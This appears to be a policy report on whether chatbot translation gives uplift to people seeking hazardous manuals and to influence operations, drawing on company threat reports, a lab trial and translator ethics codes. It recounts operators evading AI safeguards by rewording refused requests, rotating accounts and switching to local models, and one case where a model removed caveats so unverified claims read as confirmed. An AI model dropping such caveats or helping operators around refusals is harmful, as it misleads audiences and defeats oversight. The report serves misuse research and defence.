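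### Four parts of a usable text

The requester has to find a text, get it into a language they can read, have its details come through correctly, and clear up whatever it leaves unexplained. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance of success is a product:

P(usable text) = F × R × D × Q

F is the chance of finding the text, and R is the chance of then getting a readable version. D is the chance that every critical detail in that version is right, and Q is the chance that the reader can resolve any remaining questions.

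A translation request doesn't change F, because the user supplies the text, but F still affects the total uplift. If only half of the people who look for a document find it, the uplift for the whole group is half what it is for those who have it. A chatbot improves R when translation engines don't cover the language or produce gibberish in it, and improves D when it makes fewer mistakes than they do.

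A chatbot's advantage over translation engines could be largest in Q, because it can answer questions. But a requester who asks what an obscure step means, or what to do when it fails, is asking for new content, which is closer to a direct request than to translation. OpenAI's October 2025 rules allow the translation but forbid the explanation, so a model that followed them exactly would improve Q only by translating clearly. It is unclear how well models keep the two apart. Fu and colleagues found that Llama 2 tended to keep answering once it had started, and a similar tendency might lead a model from translating to explaining. No published study seems to have tested whether translating dangerous instructions makes a model more willing to explain them.

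### Forty details in a repair manual

An invented example shows how much small differences in accuracy can matter. Someone buys an old industrial sewing machine, and the only repair manual is in a language they can't read. It contains 40 critical details, such as part names, clearances and the order of steps, and the machine won't run if any of them is wrong. If a translation tool gets each detail wrong with probability e, the chance that all 40 are right is

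D = (1 − e)^40

Suppose a set of instructions has 40 details that must all be translated correctly, and a tool's errors are independent of one another. A tool that gets 5 per cent of details wrong has a 13 per cent chance of getting them all right, and one that gets 1 per cent wrong has a 67 per cent chance. If the tools are otherwise equally useful, the better one gives an uplift of 54 percentage points over the other, although both get at least 95 per cent of the details right. The error rates are invented, and the true rates for a given translation engine or chatbot would depend on the language and the subject.

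The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the reader can't correct them, but many readers can correct some. A mechanic would know that a clearance of three centimetres must be a mistake, and anyone can look for disagreements between the outputs of two translation engines. If the reader corrects a share c of the errors, the error rate falls to e(1 − c).

| Share of errors the reader corrects | All details right, 5% error rate | All details right, 1% error rate | Uplift |
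|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 67% | 54 points |
| Half | 36% | 82% | 46 points |
| 80% | 67% | 92% | 25 points |
| 95% | 90% | 98% | 8 points |

Diagrams need no translation and numerals usually carry over unchanged, so fewer than 40 details may be at risk of mistranslation. If 20 are at risk and no errors are corrected, the chances are again 36 and 82 per cent.

Errors also tend to cluster, because an engine that mistranslates the name of a part will probably do so wherever the name appears. If the 40 details formed ten groups of four, each group entirely right or entirely wrong, the chances would be about 60 and 90 per cent, and the uplift would fall to about 30 points. Tolerance for error makes less difference to the uplift, which would stay at 54 points if the machine still ran with one detail wrong, because both chances would rise by 27 points.

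A better translation helps most when the reader knows too little about the subject to notice mistakes. Such a reader is also likely to struggle to carry out the instructions, even with a perfect text.

### Why a translation may add little

OpenAI allows such translations because the user already has the text and other tools could translate it. These are also reasons to expect that a translation adds little for someone seeking hazardous instructions. OpenAI gives them enough weight that its October 2025 rules make no other exception to the ban on detailed steps for, say, making a dangerous drug, even for historical or educational purposes.

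An engine's error rate between major languages may be close to a chatbot's. If the engine got 1.5 per cent of the details wrong and the chatbot 1 per cent, the uplift in the sewing machine example would be only 12 points, even for a reader who corrected none of the errors.

The requester also needs skill, equipment and materials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much a beginner can do with instructions. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI tools. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers set objectives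 but gave no protocols, so participants had to find or work out the instructions. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers.

Only 4 of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the chatbot group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

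The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without chatbots and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is stronger evidence that the work is hard than that chatbots don't help with it. It also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and obtaining these is one of the hardest parts for someone working alone.

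If the work is this hard, even a large improvement in the text may lead to few extra successes. Suppose that 6 per cent of people with usable instructions can complete a task and nobody can without them. A 54-point rise in the share of usable texts would then produce about three more successes for every 100 people who tried. The 6 per cent figure is only rough, since Hong and colleagues' participants had no reliable text to start from. It would be too low for people with training, who may also be best able to use a translated manual.

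### Why it may add more than this

Hong and colleagues did not test translation on its own. They admitted only people whose English was good enough for technical and safety protocols, so the internet group could read much of the relevant material. People who read no English would have found much less online, so the trial probably understates how much a chatbot would help them. Its models are also more than a year old, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a worst case.

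Chatbots often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the DNA assembly task. A faithful translation doesn't depend on the model knowing such details, because they come from the original text. Translating an expert's manual may therefore help a reader more than asking the same chatbot to write instructions. This weakens the idea that translation is always less dangerous, at least when the requester has found a good text.

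In *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that translation can add a lot. He imagines militants in Africa capturing a Russian heavy machine gun that none of them can operate. They find a Russian manual and an English video, use AI to translate both into Bambara, a West African language, and learn to use and maintain the gun. Brobst wants AI companies to strengthen safeguards on translating technical and operational manuals for conventional weapons, and to give these weapons about as much attention as chemical, biological and nuclear ones.

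The scenario is plausible, and it avoids the biggest objection from the laboratory trial because the militants already have the weapon and some experience of fighting. But it is hypothetical, and Brobst doesn't compare AI with the next best tool. If one member of the group reads French, a translation engine could translate the Russian manual into French, and the chatbot might add little. It would add more if the group could read only Bambara and translation engines handled that language badly.

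Brobst argues more broadly that making information easier to get increases the chance that someone will use it, even if it was already available elsewhere. This is a reasonable objection to OpenAI's argument, which compares what tools can do rather than what people will bother to do. Someone might give up if a translation engine produced garbled text but continue if a chatbot produced a clear translation. Brobst's main historical comparison is less convincing. He attributes much of the difference in deaths between the Oklahoma City bombing (168) and the Boston Marathon bombing (5) to the Oklahoma City bombers' better knowledge, planning and logistics. By his own account, though, they learned partly from military training, so the comparison also supports the view that skill matters more than documents.

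There is some evidence that militants have used AI in this way. *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, a study by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, looks at Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. It was published on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, who named tools including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. A news summary, *Boko Haram’s AI Use Signals Wider Security Threat*, lists translating technical information among the uses, along with fixing weapons and refining attack plans. The interviews are good evidence that the group used AI for more than propaganda, but they can't show how much translation added, because they offer no comparison with similar fighters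 who had only a translation engine.

Chatbots can also explain a text, which may be their largest advantage over translation engines. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners benefit less than experts because they may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. If so, explanation would help most when the requester already knows something about the subject, and accurate translation would matter most to a beginner. Participants in both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

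No published trial or threat assessment from 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate the effect of translation. Researchers could do so safely with a harmless manual like the one in the example. They would give participants a manual in a language they can't read and randomly assign them to a translation engine, a chatbot that only translates, a chatbot that also answers questions, or a professional translation. They would then count the details each participant got right and check whether the machine ran. With about 93 people per group, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups with success rates of 30 and 50 per cent. Including some participants with mechanical training would show how much the ability to correct errors reduces the uplift.

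### What translators' codes require

Someone could also hire a human translator instead of using a chatbot, but that costs money and takes time, and the translator may refuse the job. Chu and colleagues read the code of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters (IAPTI) as requiring members to refuse texts on weapon production.

IAPTI's *Code of Ethics* is less specific. Article 2.4 tells members to avoid practices that could encourage others to act against the public interest, break the law or damage the profession. The code doesn't mention weapons, harmful texts or a duty to refuse a text because of its content. Article 2.4 could well apply to a translator who knows that the client plans to use the weapons manual being translated. It would be strange to read the article as stopping the same translator from working on the manual for a court or a police force.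 The article concerns what the work might lead to, which depends on the client as well as the text.

Chu and colleagues also say that a morally conscious person would stop and report harmful material. IAPTI's code gives little support for reporting a client. Article 2.5 requires members to keep clients' material confidential unless circumstances beyond their control (force majeure) make disclosure unavoidable. The code's duty to report concerns colleagues whose conduct harms the profession.

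Other codes put more emphasis on accuracy. The first duty in the American Translators Association's *Code of Ethics and Professional Practice Commentary* (2020) is to convey meaning "faithfully, accurately, and impartially". The association's newer code, the *ATA Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibility* (2023), opens with honesty and integrity towards clients, colleagues and the public, and tells members to avoid conduct that brings the profession into disrepute. A translator could cite that rule when turning down a manual for a violent client, but the decision is still theirs.

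Scholars have criticised the codes for giving too little ethical guidance. Lambert, in *How ethical are codes of ethics*, argues that they present the translator as a neutral conduit, partly to reassure clients, and that this overrides ethical judgement. McDonough Dolmaya (2011), in *Moral ambiguity*, whose subtitle refers to the codes' "shortcomings", examined seventeen codes to see whether their principles were similar and addressed the problems translators are likely to face.

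Some translators refuse work because of its content. In *Ethical Question*, a discussion that Nepali_English started on the translators' website ProZ, one contributor described reading a project and declining it because they didn't want to help make the material public. The same person said that the code of BDÜ, a German translators' association, obliges members to turn down illegal or harmful jobs. A forum post is weak evidence of what that code requires, but it shows that professionals disagree about how neutral they should be.

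Translators' professional codes leave room for judgement about the client and the purpose, so the comparison with human translators doesn't establish that a model should refuse every harmful text. A model often knows neither the client nor the purpose.

### What the Mehanna case decided

The conviction of Tarek Mehanna, an American, for supporting al-Qaeda is a less clear-cut legal example than Chu and colleagues suggest. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard his appeal.

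According to the First Circuit's *United States v. Mehanna* (2013), prosecutors based the material support charges on two sets of activities. In February 2004, Mehanna travelled to Yemen to look for a terrorist training camp, found none, and went home after a week. In 2005 he began translating Arabic material, some of it from al-Qaeda, into English for at-Tibyan, a website for people sympathetic to al-Qaeda. The jury convicted him on all seven counts, four related to terrorism and three to false statements, and the judge sentenced him to seventeen and a half years in prison.

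Prosecutors argued that the translations were a "service" to al-Qaeda, a form of support that the law prohibits. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict only if Mehanna had acted in coordination with al-Qaeda or at its direction. The appeals court upheld these instructions, following an earlier Supreme Court ruling that "service" covers concerted activity but not independent advocacy. It also rejected the defence's claim that the translator must have a direct connection to the group.

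The court did not decide whether Mehanna's translations met this test. The jury had returned a general verdict, without specifying whether it relied on the trip, the translations or both. Under a Supreme Court precedent, if one of two grounds for a conviction lacks enough evidence, the verdict stands as long as the evidence supports the other. The judges found the evidence about the Yemen trip ample and said they had "no occasion to examine" whether the translations would have been enough. The government argued that the jury had very probably relied on the trip.

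The Center for Constitutional Rights, an American legal group that supported Mehanna's appeal, objected to the theory itself. In *United States v. Mehanna (Amicus)*, it describes the translations as a religious text and the subtitles of a publicly available video. It argues that they are protected speech because Mehanna neither made them at a terrorist group's request nor supplied them to one. A commentary on the legal website Lawfare argues that the judgment is more informative about free speech than some had thought, because the court had to find the jury instructions on the translations adequate to affirm the conviction.

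In 2019 the same court overturned a man's conviction for conspiring to support ISIS because the trial judge had wrongly defined "coordination" for the jury, according to Justia's summary of *United States v. Wright*. His other convictions stood.

The Mehanna judgment gives Chu and colleagues only limited support. It confirms that translating for a terrorist group can be a crime, but whether it is one depends on the translator's relationship with the group, which a chatbot can't determine from the text. The material in the case was also religious and political rather than technical, so the court had no reason to consider the translation of weapon instructions.

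## Extremist groups and influence operations that translate with AI

People who translate propaganda want to reach readers, so they need less accuracy than someone who translates a manual to follow its instructions. A single wrong measurement can make a manual useless, but an article accusing a government of corruption still makes its point if a few phrases are clumsy. Propagandists gain less from polishing a translation than from publishing a lot, quickly, in languages that nobody on their team speaks.

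Translation errors matter to these groups mainly because they can reveal who wrote a text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that people in Russia were promoting with ChatGPT. An article on its website, which ChatGPT had not written, called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" of socialists, liberals and greens "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so OpenAI concluded that someone had probably machine-translated a Slavic original. Readers could still follow the article, but the mistake gave investigators a clue to its origin. When the same operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts, they told it to hide any sign that they were Russian.

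### Who reports these cases

Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose chatbots the operators used. The companies can read the prompts and match the output to posts online, which outside researchers can't do. But they choose which cases to publish, and they have an interest in showing that their response worked. Anthropic says the cases in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) are its most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. The report also measures uplift against having no AI, which makes a chatbot's translation look more useful than a comparison with Google Translate would.

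Both companies rate audiences on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. In category 1, the content stayed in one community on one platform. In category 2, it appeared on several platforms without reaching real communities. In category 4, mainstream media picked it up. The companies assign the ratings themselves, and at least one has been corrected because of outside research. OpenAI first put the Russian operation Stop News in category 3 because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Researchers, including the French government agency VIGINUM, which tracks foreign interference online, then found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had used technical flaws to add their content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to 2.

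Google's public evidence on translation is less specific. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026 edition) emphasises hacking, with gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. According to a summary on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Google has also seen influence operators use its Gemini models for research, content creation and "localization". Localization could mean translating an article or writing a new one for a local audience.

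The table lists operations in which a chatbot translated text or moved material from one language to another. OpenAI reported the first seven and Anthropic the last three, and both companies banned the accounts involved.

| Operation | Work between languages | Other work by the model | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelganger (Russia, 2024) | Articles from Russian into English and French | Comments in five languages, headlines, Facebook posts | 2 at most |
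| International Union of Virtual Media (Iran, 2024) | Long articles, languages not reported | New articles, headlines, website tags | 2 at most |
| VAGue Focus (China, 2025) | Emails and messages from Chinese into English | Posts and biographies for fake journalists | Low 2 |
| Helgoland Bite (Russia, 2025) | Short messages from Russian into German | German articles and comments | High 2 |
| Stop News (Russia, 2025) | Video scripts from Russian into French | Scripts, descriptions, hashtags, prompts for video models | 2 |
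| Trolling Stone (Russian speakers and a user in Pakistan, 2026) | Articles from Russian into Argentinian Spanish | Local news, comments from fake readers | Low 4 |
| Fish Food (Russia, 2026) | A list of services into English | Posts in Russian, English and Spanish | High 3 |
| Russian state media (2026) | Moldovan and Romanian news into Russian, Telegram posts into Spanish | Headlines, captions, voice-over scripts | Not given |
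| Three Iranian state bodies (2026) | Government bulletins into posts, with work in six languages | Campaign plans, manuals, invented personas | 3 |
| LKM Company, an advertising agency (France, 2026) | Real news rewritten for sites in about 20 languages | Original articles for fake newsrooms | 2 |

### Translation as one step among several

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covered the first two cases. Doppelganger was already known for copying the look of real news websites to undermine support for Ukraine. According to Michigan Public (2024), the US Treasury had linked it to the Kremlin. Doppelganger used ChatGPT to translate and edit articles for its sites. OpenAI said the operations it found that spring produced more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have alone, but it found no meaningful increase in their audiences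 as a result.

The Stop News operation used translation as one step in making videos. OpenAI exposed the operation in *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), but it came back the next year. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes its methods. The operators pasted a long Russian text into ChatGPT, asked for a video script based on it, had the script translated into French, and then asked for a description and hashtags that would do well in searches. Some of the videos featured an AI-generated newsreader praising Russia's role in Africa. A caption in one video misspelled "ses" as "ces", a mistake that wasn't in ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI inferred that someone had transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody who knew French had checked it, so the operation could publish in a language that at least some of its staff couldn't proofread.

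In the Trolling Stone case, Russian speakers defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. They had ChatGPT translate articles about his case from Russian into Argentinian Spanish, and other accounts in the network wrote comments to make the articles look popular. One user also had ChatGPT translate instructions for running the operation from Russian into English, apparently for a colleague in Pakistan. The instructions included how many posts to publish each day and how to make fake accounts convincing.

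The Russian state media cases are closer to ordinary newsroom work. According to Anthropic, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian articles. A contractor produced Latin American Spanish articles for Sputnik from Telegram posts. Some of this material was false or unverified. In one of these operations, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed. That instruction is stronger evidence of bad faith than a plain translation request.

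Many operators skip translation and ask for a new text in the target language. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who prompted in Chinese for English comments, in the voices of ordinary Americans, saying that data centres raise electricity bills. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) reports that a suspected Chinese campaign used ChatGPT to produce Spanish articles with anti-American opinions. A chatbot will write most of what these operators want, so they have little need for one that translates what it refuses to write. For example, it will usually write a short comment about electricity prices on request, so the compliance gap for this material is probably close to zero.

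### Conversations in a language the operator doesn't speak

Translation probably helps more when an operator has to hold a conversation. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes VAGue Focus, an operation whose accounts posed as journalists and consultants in Europe and Turkey. The operators regularly had messages translated from Chinese into English, and these seemed designed to get information from the recipients. One message offered $2,000 an hour for an interview on American economic policy, and others offered money for classified documents. OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had received these offers, and the operators seemed to get few replies.

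Anthropic found a more capable use of AI translation in a Chinese operation, which it classed as surveillance, aimed at Uyghurs in Syria. The operator spoke no Arabic. Over several days, Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies in real time. The operator also had it play an Arabic-speaking expert and check the messages for dialect, military terms and psychological effect. The operator aimed to pay people for information about Uyghur units that had recently joined the Syrian army. A translation engine could have translated some of the messages, but it wouldn't have adjusted the tone or judged whether a message sounded right.

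OpenAI found in October 2025 that scammers also mostly asked ChatGPT for simple tasks such as translation. One group, probably in Cambodia, wrote a fake group chat in Chinese between an investment expert and several eager clients, then had ChatGPT translate it all at once.

### What determines the audience

Most of these operations did not gain large audiences, which suggests that poor translation was not the main obstacle to reaching people. By August 2025, the main X account of Stop News had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four reposts. A YouTube channel linked to the operation did better, with about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos widely or cited them in the media.

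The best evidence on what does affect views comes from Fish Food, an operation linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes seven posts that one user generated with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The wording differed a little between the posts, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it is hard to attribute a more than 2,600-fold difference in views to the prose.

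Anthropic similarly found that most of the content in its nine influence cases drew little or no real engagement, and that the exceptions relied on state media, radio or television. One operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo. According to the investigative project All Eyes On Wagner, the Russian mercenary group Wagner had created and funded the station. Anthropic rated the operation category 4 because the station broadcast the material every day and local news outlets carried it.

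Trolling Stone also reached category 4, because regional news sites in Argentina published some of its articles. The quality of the Spanish may well have mattered, since an editor would be more likely to accept an article that sounded local. OpenAI couldn't establish how the articles got onto the sites, so the operators may have relied on contacts or payment. The operation's own Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers.

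LKM Company's network published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites and amplified them with more than 250 fake commenting accounts, but Anthropic found that most of the articles it identified had little visible engagement.

### Was ordinary machine translation enough?

The Burke Institute comes closest to a test of how propaganda fares without a chatbot's translation. Some of its articles were apparently machine-translated, badly enough for OpenAI to notice, while ChatGPT wrote only the posts that promoted them. The campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of category 3, above Stop News, which used ChatGPT for its French. The comparison is loose because followers of the Telegram channels may never have read the website, and the two operations had different audiences and budgets. But it doesn't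 support the idea that a propagandist needs a chatbot's translation to find readers.

The operators could also copy fluent text that others had written instead of translating. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to experts on the institute's site and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some with the wrong author.

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that VIGINUM exposed under the name Portal Kombat. Its German site regularly reposted, word for word, the posts of a Telegram channel called Nachhall von Helgoland ("Echo of Helgoland"). The channel claimed to be independent local news, but the Helgoland Bite operation was writing posts for it with ChatGPT. The posts were already in German, so the Pravda site didn't need to translate them.

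The channel had only 1,755 subscribers, and OpenAI gave no readership figures for the reposts, so it's unclear from this case whether Pravda's readers care about translation quality. A direct test would compare visits to the network's machine-translated articles with visits to articles it copied from native-language sources, on the same site in the same week. If the difference were small, the network would lose little even if every chatbot refused to translate for it.

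Better translation might still help an operation avoid detection. Machine-translation errors helped OpenAI identify the Burke Institute as Russian. One of the campaign's channels posed as an American outlet, but its profile offered "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". Chatbots also leave traces, though. Several operators removed the long dashes that readers associate with AI writing, which left a garbled sentence in one article published in Ghana.

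### Extremist groups

Much less public evidence exists about how violent extremist groups translate with AI. None of Anthropic's nine influence cases involved a jihadist or neo-Nazi group, and terrorism isn't one of the seven areas of harm its report covers. Such groups may rarely use Claude, or Anthropic may not have published the cases it found. The OpenAI and Anthropic reports are therefore poor evidence that these groups aren't translating with AI.

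Boko Haram's documented uses of AI include translating technical information, which is closer to translating a manual than to spreading propaganda. Ryan Brobst's machine-gun scenario is a warning, not a documented case.

Before chatbots, volunteers such as Tarek Mehanna in the at-Tibyan network translated extremist propaganda. A network like that depended on people who knew both languages, sympathised with the cause and would accept some legal risk. With a chatbot, the translator no longer needs to know both languages, at least when both are major ones, and fewer people have to know about the work. One supporter with a laptop could translate a speech into ten languages in an afternoon.

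Besides translating, volunteers chose texts that would appeal to readers in their own country and could spot mistakes before publication. Catching mistakes may matter more to a religious movement than to a fake news site, because a misquoted scripture could damage the movement's authority with the people it wants to persuade. A group that still has bilingual members would probably have a chatbot draft translations for them to correct, which would save time but still require their skills.

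Researchers could look for signs that chatbots help extremist groups translate their material, even without access to anyone's account. Many groups publish dated material, so a study could record how many languages each release appeared in, and how many days each translation took, before and after capable chatbots became available. A sudden increase in languages or a shorter delay would suggest that chatbots had helped. However, improved translation engines could cause the same changes, and groups also gain or lose translators for unrelated reasons, such as arrests. Comparing languages that engines have handled well for years with languages that only recent chatbots handle well would help to distinguish the effect of chatbots from that of engines.

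### What a refusal would have changed

Most of the translation requests in these cases contained nothing that would give a model a reason to refuse. The texts included claims that data centres raise electricity bills, that France exploits its former colonies, and that an arrested man was innocent. Many people sincerely hold such views, and journalists and researchers need to read the articles in translation. Chu and colleagues did not test propaganda of this kind, and a filter strict enough to stop it would also block ordinary political argument.

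If the model had refused to translate, Doppelganger, the Iranian virtual media site, Stop News and Trolling Stone could have used a translation engine for their articles, probably with some loss of polish. Russian state media and the Iranian state bodies could presumably also have hired translators. Translation was a minor use for Helgoland Bite and Fish Food, so refusing it would have left most of their work unaffected. LKM's network would have lost an efficient way to rewrite articles in many languages, but could have combined a translation engine with a cheaper model. The recruiter in Syria would have lost the most, although the messages were probably too friendly and ordinary for a filter to catch.

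The companies' reports include some refusals, but these concerned planning or writing. In the clearest example, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The campaign's first hashtag, meaning "right-wing symbiont", was slightly unidiomatic Japanese, and a more natural version appeared in November. OpenAI found little engagement with either.

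Other refusals may have reduced the harm without stopping the operation. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants in a text meant to make security forces act against them. The operator switched to claims from anonymous sources and the propaganda continued, but anyone the text would have named was probably safer. In Malaysia, a commercial platform for manipulating elections met several refusals and negotiated milder wording each time. ChatGPT also refused to write inflammatory attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying for the users behind the data-centre comments.

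Refusals could catch more extremist propaganda than state propaganda, because a text that praises a massacre is easier to recognise than an article about tariffs. But GPT-5.2, for example, rarely refused to translate hateful texts, and under OpenAI's October 2025 exception for supplied text, a model would also translate praise for violent extremism. A group that met a refusal could still use a translation engine or a model on its own computer.

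### Looking at the account instead of the text

OpenAI describes translation as part of a "gray zone" of requests that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. It says that it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges. The advantage of this approach comes from simple probability. If the signals are independent,

odds that an account belongs to an operation = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

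where each L is how many times more common a signal is among operators than among other users.

In an invented example, 1 account in 100,000 belongs to an influence operation, and operators are 10 times as likely as other users to translate political articles. A company that blocked everyone who translated them would block about 10,000 other users for each operator. Suppose an account also connects through a VPN that hides its location (50 times as common among operators), asks for posts in batches of 50 (20 times as common) and produces text that appears word for word on several supposedly unrelated social media accounts (100 times as common). Together, the four signals multiply the odds that the account belongs to an operation by a million, to 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91 per cent.

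Real signals overlap, so the true probability would be lower. Some also fit people who deserve protection, such as dissidents in Iran, China and Russia, who need VPNs to reach ChatGPT or Claude and may well translate political articles. Matching the output to a network of fake accounts is much stronger evidence than a VPN, but it takes investigators' time and usually happens after the text is published.

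This kind of work found operations that no check on a text would have caught. Anthropic linked LKM's 70 websites to a single account through their shared infrastructure. It identified the Central African operation after a tip from All Eyes On Wagner, and a tip from OpenAI about a returning operator led it to a network in Kenya. Companies can also pass account names and web addresses to social media platforms, which are better placed to remove the posts.

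However, bans often come late. LKM's sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network probably had at least eleven more weeks to publish.

Some banned operators also come back or try to. After OpenAI banned them, Stop News returned to ChatGPT and a Philippine marketing company tried several times to return. In Bangladesh, one man rotated through 29 Claude accounts to generate fake news. Others move to a different provider. OpenAI linked an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor OpenAI had banned in 2024. A chatbot ban also doesn't remove an operator's posts or accounts on other platforms. Some of the X accounts in a Chinese network that OpenAI banned in 2025 kept posting afterwards.

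It is hard to tell how much the bans have achieved overall, because nobody can observe what the operators would have done without them. VIGINUM found that Stop News used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta exposed it, which suggests that publicity can change an operation's methods, but the operation kept translating into French. Google's *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026) reports that new pro-Russian influence assets have developed quickly across several large campaigns since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Bans haven't prevented that growth, though it might have been faster without them.

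Refusals and bans on ChatGPT don't stop operators from using a model on their own machines. The Chinese user who asked about Takaichi described an operation with hundreds of staff and locally installed Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. Qwen3 was the most likely to translate harmful text in Chu and colleagues' tests, so a group with a copy of it would hardly need ChatGPT for translation.

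Some Chinese operators still use American chatbots, and OpenAI says it doesn't know why. This lets the companies learn things they would miss if the operators worked elsewhere. While investigating AI-generated social media posts, OpenAI found the website of the Burke Institute, which had copied research and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. If ChatGPT had refused to write those posts, the operators might have used another tool, and OpenAI might never have found the website. That is an argument for letting some suspicious requests through while investigators watch the account, though it is much weaker when a single translation could cause serious harm.
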